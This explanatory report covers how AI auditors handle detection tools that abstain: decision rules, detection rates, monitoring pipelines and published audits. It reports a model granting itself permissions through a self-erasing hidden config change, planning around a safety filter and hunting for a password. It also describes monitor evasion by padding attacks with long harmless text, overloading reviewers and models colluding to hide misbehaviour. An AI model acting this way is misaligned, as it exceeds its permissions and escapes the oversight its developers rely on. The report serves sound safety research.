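| Tuned confidence threshold | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 1.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Conformal, one threshold for both labels | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Conformal, one threshold for each label | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

The tuned confidence threshold passed as few violations as the better conformal rule and flagged fewer compliant cases. The images were synthetic and each had exactly one violation, which made the task easier, but all four rules had the same advantage.

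In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three language models debated multiple-choice questions with ten options. In 586 of 4,158 cases, the models agreed on a wrong answer. Conformal sets with a 95% coverage guarantee contained more than one option in 81.9% of these wrong agreements, so those cases would go to a person. Simple thresholds on probability or entropy would send 79.4% to 80.0% of them. The conformal sets would also send 31.9% of the correct agreements to a person, compared with 26.8% to 35.1% for the thresholds.

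The error rates in these studies are little evidence of how probes or activation oracles would perform, but the reason for the similar results applies to any tool with a single confidence score. An auditor who wants fewer errors at the same answer rate needs a better score. A conformal rule adds a coverage guarantee and, with more than two options, a list of the answers that remain plausible. A tuned threshold can also have a guarantee, since Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure bounds its selective risk.

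Coverage guarantees also lead to more abstention when an auditor asks many questions about one model. In the passport study, the sets for the 14 requirements were all correct for only 27% of images. Raising the coverage target for each requirement to 99.3% increased this to 91%, but the software then flagged at least 96% of the images for a retake.

### Can a language model follow a stated abstention rule?

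An activation oracle is a language model, so an auditor might tell it to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Moon tested how well ordinary language models follow such instructions. In the main experiments, Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the score for abstaining, t, and told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t.

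At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, though a higher threshold should have led to more abstention. The models also barely responded to the threshold when the prompt included the probability that their answer was right.

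Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 even these scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, changed their abstention rate by less than five points when Moon raised t from 0.5 to 0.9 with the extra line in place.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. A program prompted the model to judge whether its answer was correct, read the probability of "yes", recalibrated that probability on labelled questions and compared it with t. The program answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly scored higher than the prompt with the extra line, but at 0.75 the scores were too close to tell which was better. When Moon recalibrated the program on one set of questions and used it on a harder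 set, its score at 0.75 was lower than always abstaining would have earned.

The study did not include activation oracles, but it gives auditors good reason to set the threshold in a program. An oracle that often writes "undetermined" may not be applying the threshold in its prompt.

### Who loses the answers?

Abstention can raise accuracy overall and lower it for some groups. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of English conversations and 40% of conversations in other languages, which make up a tenth of the total, so its overall accuracy is 85%. Suppose also that in each group the probe's confidence, counted as negative when its answer is wrong, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, overall accuracy rises to 94%. Accuracy on English rises to 98%, but accuracy on other languages falls to 32%, because most of the confident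 answers in that group are wrong. The probe also answers only 33% of the conversations in other languages, compared with 62% of the English ones.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found such effects in real classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On five datasets of images and text, abstaining more often could raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, and it lowered some groups' accuracy. The problem was worst when a classifier relied on a misleading cue, such as a background that usually appears with one label. When training had already given the groups similar accuracy, abstention helped all of them.

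Conformal guarantees can hide a similar gap. In the passport study, ordinary conformal sets reached about 90% coverage overall, but for one requirement they contained the correct label for only 37% of violations, which were much rarer than compliant cases. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised this to 89%. In an audit, deceptive conversations would be the rare label, so a tool could miss most of them and still have good overall coverage.

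Separate thresholds equalise coverage but not usefulness. Wang and colleagues calibrated each subject separately and got close to 95% coverage in every subject. By the end of the debate, the average set contained 1.01 of the ten options in mathematics and 6.91 in law. If the system acted as soon as a set contained a single option, it answered 98% of mathematics questions and 6% of law questions. An auditor should therefore report each group's answer rate next to its error rate.

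## What should a safety decision do when the tool abstains?

When a tool reports "undetermined", somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, stop a conversation or let an agent carry on. They can usually *clear* the case and treat the model as honest, *flag* it and treat the model as deceptive, or send it for *further review* by a slower and more reliable method. The best choice depends on how probable deception is and how bad each mistake would be.

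### Clear, flag or review

Suppose a missed deception costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. Suppose also that a review always finds the truth. If p is the probability that the model is deceptive, the expected costs are:

- clear: 20p
- flag: 1 − p
- review: 0.5.

Review has an expected loss of 0.5, so clearing is better than review when 20p < 0.5 (p below 2.5%), and flagging is better when 1 − p < 0.5 (p above 50%). Everything in between should go to review. This is Chow's rule with unequal losses for the two kinds of error.

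Without a review option, the decision-maker should switch from clearing to flagging when 20p = 1 − p, or p = 1/21 (about 4.8%). At that point either choice has an expected loss of about 0.95, so a review that adds more loss than this is never worthwhile.

Real reviews also miss some deceptions. If a review catches only 80% of them, its expected loss rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 20p = 0.5 + 4p. Review is then the best choice only when p is between 3.1% and 10%. Above 10%, flagging the case at once has a lower expected loss than risking that a reviewer wrongly clears it.

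As Torrielli and colleagues point out, such thresholds are in the right place only if p is calibrated.

### Abstention as evidence

Suppose 2% of models like the one under audit are deceptive. On that figure alone, the auditor should clear the model. But suppose the tool abstains, and that it generally abstains on 10% of honest models and 40% of deceptive ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of deception is now

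(0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.106 ≈ 7.5%.

The case should therefore go to review. An auditor who ignored the abstention and relied on the 2% would have cleared it.

The ratio of the two abstention rates, here 4, determines how much an abstention changes the probability. Any ratio above about 1.26 raises the probability from 2% to above the 2.5% threshold. If the tool abstained equally often on both kinds of model, an abstention would leave the probability at 2%. If it abstained on only 5% of deceptive models, an abstention would lower the probability to 1%.

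The table extends the example to 10,000 models. It assumes that the tool wrongly reports 2% of honest models as deceptive and 10% of deceptive models as honest.

| The tool's report | Honest models | Deceptive models | Probability of deception | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honest" | 8,624 | 20 | 0.2% | Clear |
| "Undetermined" | 980 | 80 | 7.5% | Review |
| "Deceptive" | 196 | 100 | 34% | Review |

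Even a report of "deceptive" leads to review here, because honest models are so common that they account for two thirds of these reports. Following the last column gives a total cost of 1,078. Clearing the undetermined cases instead would raise the total to 2,148, and flagging them would raise it to 1,528.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 2%, which nobody can measure directly. If only 0.2% of models were deceptive, an abstention would raise the probability to 0.8%, and the auditor should still clear the case. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic argued partly from the record of earlier models, which had been in use for some time without consistently defying instructions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic admits this.

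### Measuring the rates on planted behaviours

An auditor can estimate the abstention rates by running the tool on models with planted deceptions and on similar models without them, but small samples make the estimates imprecise. If the tool abstains on 8 of 20 planted models, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 64%. If it abstains on 10 of 100 honest models, the interval runs from 5% to 18%. Given the extremes of these intervals, an abstention could raise a 2% probability of deception to anywhere between 2.2% and 21%, which is too wide a range for the auditor to tell whether to clear the case or review it.

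In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports tests of this kind for its audits as a whole, which combine several methods.

| Target model | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Subtle misalignment, optimised to be hard to discover | Human investigators found it |
| Ten versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Various quirks, produced by written instructions | An automated audit caught seven |
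| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment from realistic training | The audit caught all four |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undermining Anthropic, with no training to hide it | A person and an automated agent caught all three and flagged neither of two benign models |
| The most recent test model | Putting flaws into code, but only after using one memory file across several sessions | The audit missed it |

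These results are consistent with a wide range of detection rates. Catching three out of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 37%, and catching seven out of ten with a rate as low as 39%. The exercises used different auditors and different behaviours, so adding up the counts would not give a meaningful overall rate.

Anthropic's monitoring detected the behaviour that the last audit missed, and the company notes that its staff don't currently use models in a way that would trigger it. But the example shows that a detection rate applies to a particular kind of behaviour. An audit that reliably catches constant misbehaviour may have almost no chance of catching a model that misbehaves only in its third session.

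Rates may not transfer to other target models either. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B using facts about authors, such as their native language. Claude Opus 4.8 can infer most of these facts from the text itself, so the same test would not show whether the tool finds hidden knowledge in Claude Opus 4.8.

Their test for fabrication has a similar limit. It gives the model clerical tasks that a broken tool makes impossible, and keeps the cases in which the model invents a result and doesn't admit it. An auditor can use this test only on models that fabricate in such scenarios, and a model that rarely does gives few cases for measuring the detection rate. As with probes, real deceptions may also differ from the planted ones.

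### When reviewers have too little time

A decision rule can send more cases to review than people can handle. In the fabrication test, the tool wrongly flagged about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication. Suppose a company applies the tool to 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a fabrication, and the tool catches half of these. It would flag 50 real cases and 999 false ones, so reviewers would have to read about 21 transcripts to find each fabrication.

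Anthropic's monitoring pipeline faces this problem. Language models read much of the company's internal traffic with Mythos Preview and flag about 1% of it. A second automated stage discards 95% of the flags from one of the pipeline's two monitors and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week.

The filter between the monitor and the reviewers makes errors too. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of known attacks into a day's traffic, the filter passed on four of them. The monitor flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the filter passed on neither. The overall detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage, so if the monitor flags 90% of attacks and the filter passes on 80% of those, reviewers see 72%.

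When there isn't enough time to review everything, reviewers should start with the cases where a review saves the most. Without a review, the best available action costs either 20p or 1 − p, whichever is less, so the saving is

min(20p, 1 − p) − 0.5.

A review reduces the loss most at p = 4.8%, where clearing and flagging are equally bad. In the example with 10,000 models, a review reduces the loss by 0.42 for an undetermined case but only 0.16 for a case that the tool reports as deceptive. Reviewers should therefore take the undetermined cases first and flag those reported as deceptive without a review. With time for 1,000 reviews, the total loss is about 1,150 in this order and about 1,230 if they start with the cases reported as deceptive.

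This order makes sense only if flagging is an acceptable fallback. If a flag means a company abandons a model it spent a year building, the loss from a false alarm is far greater than 1, and the "deceptive" cases need review first.

### Several tools that abstain together

Suppose three tools all abstain on a model, and each abstains four times as often on deceptive models as on honest ones. If the abstentions are independent within each group, the odds of deception rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A starting probability of 2% becomes 57%, which is above the threshold for flagging. But if all three tools abstain because the model's activations are unusual in the same way, the second and third abstentions add no evidence. The probability then rises only to 7.5%, and the case should go to review.

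To tell these situations apart, the auditor needs to know how often all three tools abstain together on honest planted models and how often they do so on deceptive ones. The auditor can't tell from each tool's abstention rate alone.

The same problem affects agreement between tools that do answer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the evaluators in that audit came from the target's own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the more serious possibility that Claude models might cooperate to hide each other's misbehaviour. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and chose a substantial minority of them without using a model's scores, for example by random sampling. They saw few important misses and no signs of tampering. Random sampling helps because a shared blind spot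 can't influence which cases people read, though random samples seldom include very rare behaviours.

### Provoking an abstention

A deceptive model, or a person who wants to misuse an honest one, may benefit from making the tool abstain. If the company clears undetermined cases, either can get past the check by causing an abstention. If the company reviews those cases, an attacker can overload the reviewers with strange but harmless inputs.

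Overloading also makes abstention weaker evidence of deception. Suppose an attacker's inputs raise the abstention rate on honest cases from 10% to 40%, the same as on deceptive ones. An abstention then leaves the probability of deception at 2%, and a rule that uses up-to-date rates would start clearing cases where the tool abstains. A company should watch the abstention rate and investigate a sudden rise before updating the rule.

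Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how much an input can affect detection, although these monitors miss attacks instead of abstaining. On one hard benchmark, the first version of a monitor caught 90% of attacks, but only 5% when each attack sat between two harmless passages of 200,000 tokens. A version that reasons in writing before it answers fell from 87% to 32%. Anthropic notes that this test is less realistic because its real system checks a long transcript many times. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found one attack strategy that almost always got past both versions.

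If a tool abstained on very long transcripts, the company would at least know that it was unreliable on them. But the company would still need a rule for these cases, such as splitting the transcript into shorter parts or not letting an agent run that long without a check.

### What should happen while the review is pending?

A review takes time, and the company has to decide whether the model may operate in the meantime. Suppose an abstention has raised the probability of deception to 7.5%, a missed deception causes a loss of 20, and delaying the model causes a loss of 0.1. If letting the model run during the review risks a share s of the full loss from a missed deception, the expected loss is 0.075 × 20 × s = 1.5s. Blocking the model is then better when s is above about 7%.

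The share s depends mainly on whether people can undo the damage. An agent that edits a copy of some code can usually continue during the review, because a person can discard the changes. An agent that could send the model's weights to an outside server should wait. Anthropic similarly relies on monitoring after the fact mainly for actions whose effects are reversible or small.

The right rule also depends on how many decisions it covers. If a tool abstains on 10% of honest cases, blocking every case where it abstains would interrupt a tenth of ordinary conversations, which few companies would accept. A company might tolerate the same rule for releases, since it makes only a few each year.

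Proceeding by default also gives a company no reason to develop tools that answer more questions, since it may release a model whenever its tools report "undetermined." If undetermined results block a release, the company has a reason to improve its tools, but also a reason to choose ones that classify models as "honest" too readily. A rule that blocks by default therefore needs an independent check of how often the tool clears a deceptive model.

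Anthropic moved towards blocking with Claude Mythos Preview. It had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company kept an early version out of internal coding agents for 24 hours. During that time, a team ran about a dozen assessments, including an automated audit, attempts to make the model steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real coding requests. Research leaders reviewed the findings before they lifted the block.

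Blocking allowed time for the review, which found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, meaning a single set of bad goals behind most of what the model does. However, the review missed the most worrying behaviours, such as reckless workarounds when the model met an obstacle, which appeared only in later monitored use. Anthropic says this happened because the behaviours were rare, the automated auditor had trouble imitating very long sessions, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

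### What does "nothing was found" support?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers often include negative findings in such arguments. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". A negative finding is stronger evidence of safety the more likely the search was to find a problem if there had been one.

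Suppose the probability of deception is 10% before the search, and the search never raises a false alarm. If it detects 90% of deceptive models, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1.1%, which is low enough to clear the model at the costs above. If it detects only half, the probability falls to 5.3%, and the model should go to review. If it detects 10%, the probability falls only to 9.1%. Without a measured detection rate, a reader can't tell which case applies.

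The reader also needs to know what the search covered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an audit of a model with a planted objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Their natural language autoencoder mentioned this objective when applied to a layer just before the middle of the network. Autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits that resulted from the objective, but never the objective itself. An auditor who had read only the later layer could have truthfully reported that the tool found no such objective.

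The choice of tokens also matters. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, the researchers read the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript. If the model represents its suspicion in only 1% of the tokens, all 50 will miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). In practice, on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it. Even tokens right next to the written statement did not reveal it. Describing every token would avoid the sampling problem, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

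Activation oracles have a further gap because they answer only the questions they are asked. Anthropic warns in its introduction to these tools that they are "not exhaustive" and can't reveal what the auditor doesn't know to ask about. Answers that never mention sabotage are weak evidence of its absence if the auditor never asked about it.

A useful negative finding therefore includes the inputs, layers and tokens examined, the number of abstentions, and the detection rate on planted cases. An auditor might write: "We examined 500 coding sessions, at two layers and 50 tokens per session. The tool answered 'no' for 460 and abstained on 40. Under the same procedure, it detected 27 of 30 models with planted sabotage, so its detection rate for sabotage of this kind is at least 76%, with 95% confidence." The auditor must still decide how to treat the 40 abstentions. If the tool abstains more often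 on deceptive models, counting abstentions as "no" would hide the cases most likely to contain a problem.

Even a careful search can miss some deceptions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no sabotage of safety research in three Claude models, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In later tests that included Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. However, it reported results that "warrant close attention" when the test began partway through an act of sabotage and the model had to decide whether to continue. The negative finding, though correct for unprompted sabotage, would have been misleading about whether a model would continue sabotage already under way.

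In its risk update, Anthropic similarly treats its audits as better evidence against coherent bad goals than against misbehavior that occurs only in rare circumstances. A broad audit would probably reveal coherent bad goals unless the model was good at hiding them, but auditors may never try an input that triggers the rare misbehavior. Anthropic therefore relies more on monitoring to catch rare misbehavior.

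The conclusion about coherent goals still depends on how likely the audit was to detect them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this likelihood the "reliability of the assessment". Anthropic says it is only moderately confident that Mythos Preview cannot keep such goals secret during an audit.

### How developers handle unclear evidence

The Mythos Preview system card reports an abstention rate for an interpretability tool, which is rarely published. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser to check whether the model believed it was being tested, and a language model graded the verbaliser's descriptions. Of the turns in Anthropic's automated audits, 83.0% showed no sign of this belief, 7.6% showed it, and 9.4% were too ambiguous to classify. Even if every confident classification is right, a clearer reading could put the share of turns showing this belief anywhere from 7.6%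 to 17.0%.

Anthropic also built a probe for the same belief. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the company chose example transcripts that both methods flagged. This makes the examples more convincing but leaves the ambiguous turns unresolved.

In a further experiment, the researchers checked whether the model would behave worse if it didn't suspect a test, which is more relevant to the safety decision. They suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested and repeated the audits on an early version of the model. It cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. If suspicion has little effect on the behaviour that matters, an auditor can act without knowing exactly how often the model was suspicious. But Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that behaves well only when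 it suspects a test. It also did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

In the card, Anthropic sometimes answers one question and leaves another open. In one episode, the model searched the computer's memory for a password it needed. Sparse autoencoder features and the verbaliser's descriptions both indicated that the model represented this as risky, but Anthropic concludes that neither gives clear evidence that the model knew the action was wrong. In a second episode, the model planned a way around a safety filter. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, while the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that the model considered its plan legitimate. Reporting such a disagreement is more useful than choosing one tool's result.

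The evidence was more consistent in a third episode. An early version of Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions through a hidden change to a settings file, and designed the change to erase itself. The model wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. The verbaliser's output described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for manipulation and concealment were active. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used natural language autoencoders to find cases where Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

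During the earlier audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and registered the discrepancy only as it gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the calculation with an attribution graph, which confirmed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. This is an example of the "review" option, in which researchers use a more laborious interpretability tool to test a possibility raised by a quick one.

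During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used an internal signal that takes little compute to choose which transcripts a more compute-intensive system should read. It selected sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged any transcript on which a feature was more active than on 99% of calibration transcripts. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed innocent ones, such as those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then read the most concerning groups.

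Probes can do the same job while a model is in use. In January 2026, Anthropic described a misuse filter in which a probe on the model's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. If the classifier uses 100 times as much compute as the probe and runs on 5% of the traffic, the combination uses 6% of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. But the classifier can't correct a case that the probe wrongly clears. In case the probe is confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, the company should also send the classifier a random sample of cleared cases.

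Published overall conclusions are usually less precise than the evidence behind them. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's assessment that the alignment risk is "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A reader can't tell from this phrase whether or how an undetermined result affected the assessment.

Safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will manage the risks of their models, could specify in advance what to do when a tool abstains. Anthropic has done this for inconclusive results about dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could not rule out the need.

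Anthropic's published accounts of the Mythos Preview decision leave the consequences of interpretability results to judgement. The current version of its framework requires the company to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its risk analysis. The description of the 24-hour review explains who had to approve the findings, but not what would have happened if the assessment had been inconclusive. A more specific rule could specify the question, the maximum number of abstentions, the follow-up test and the restrictions that apply until that test is complete.
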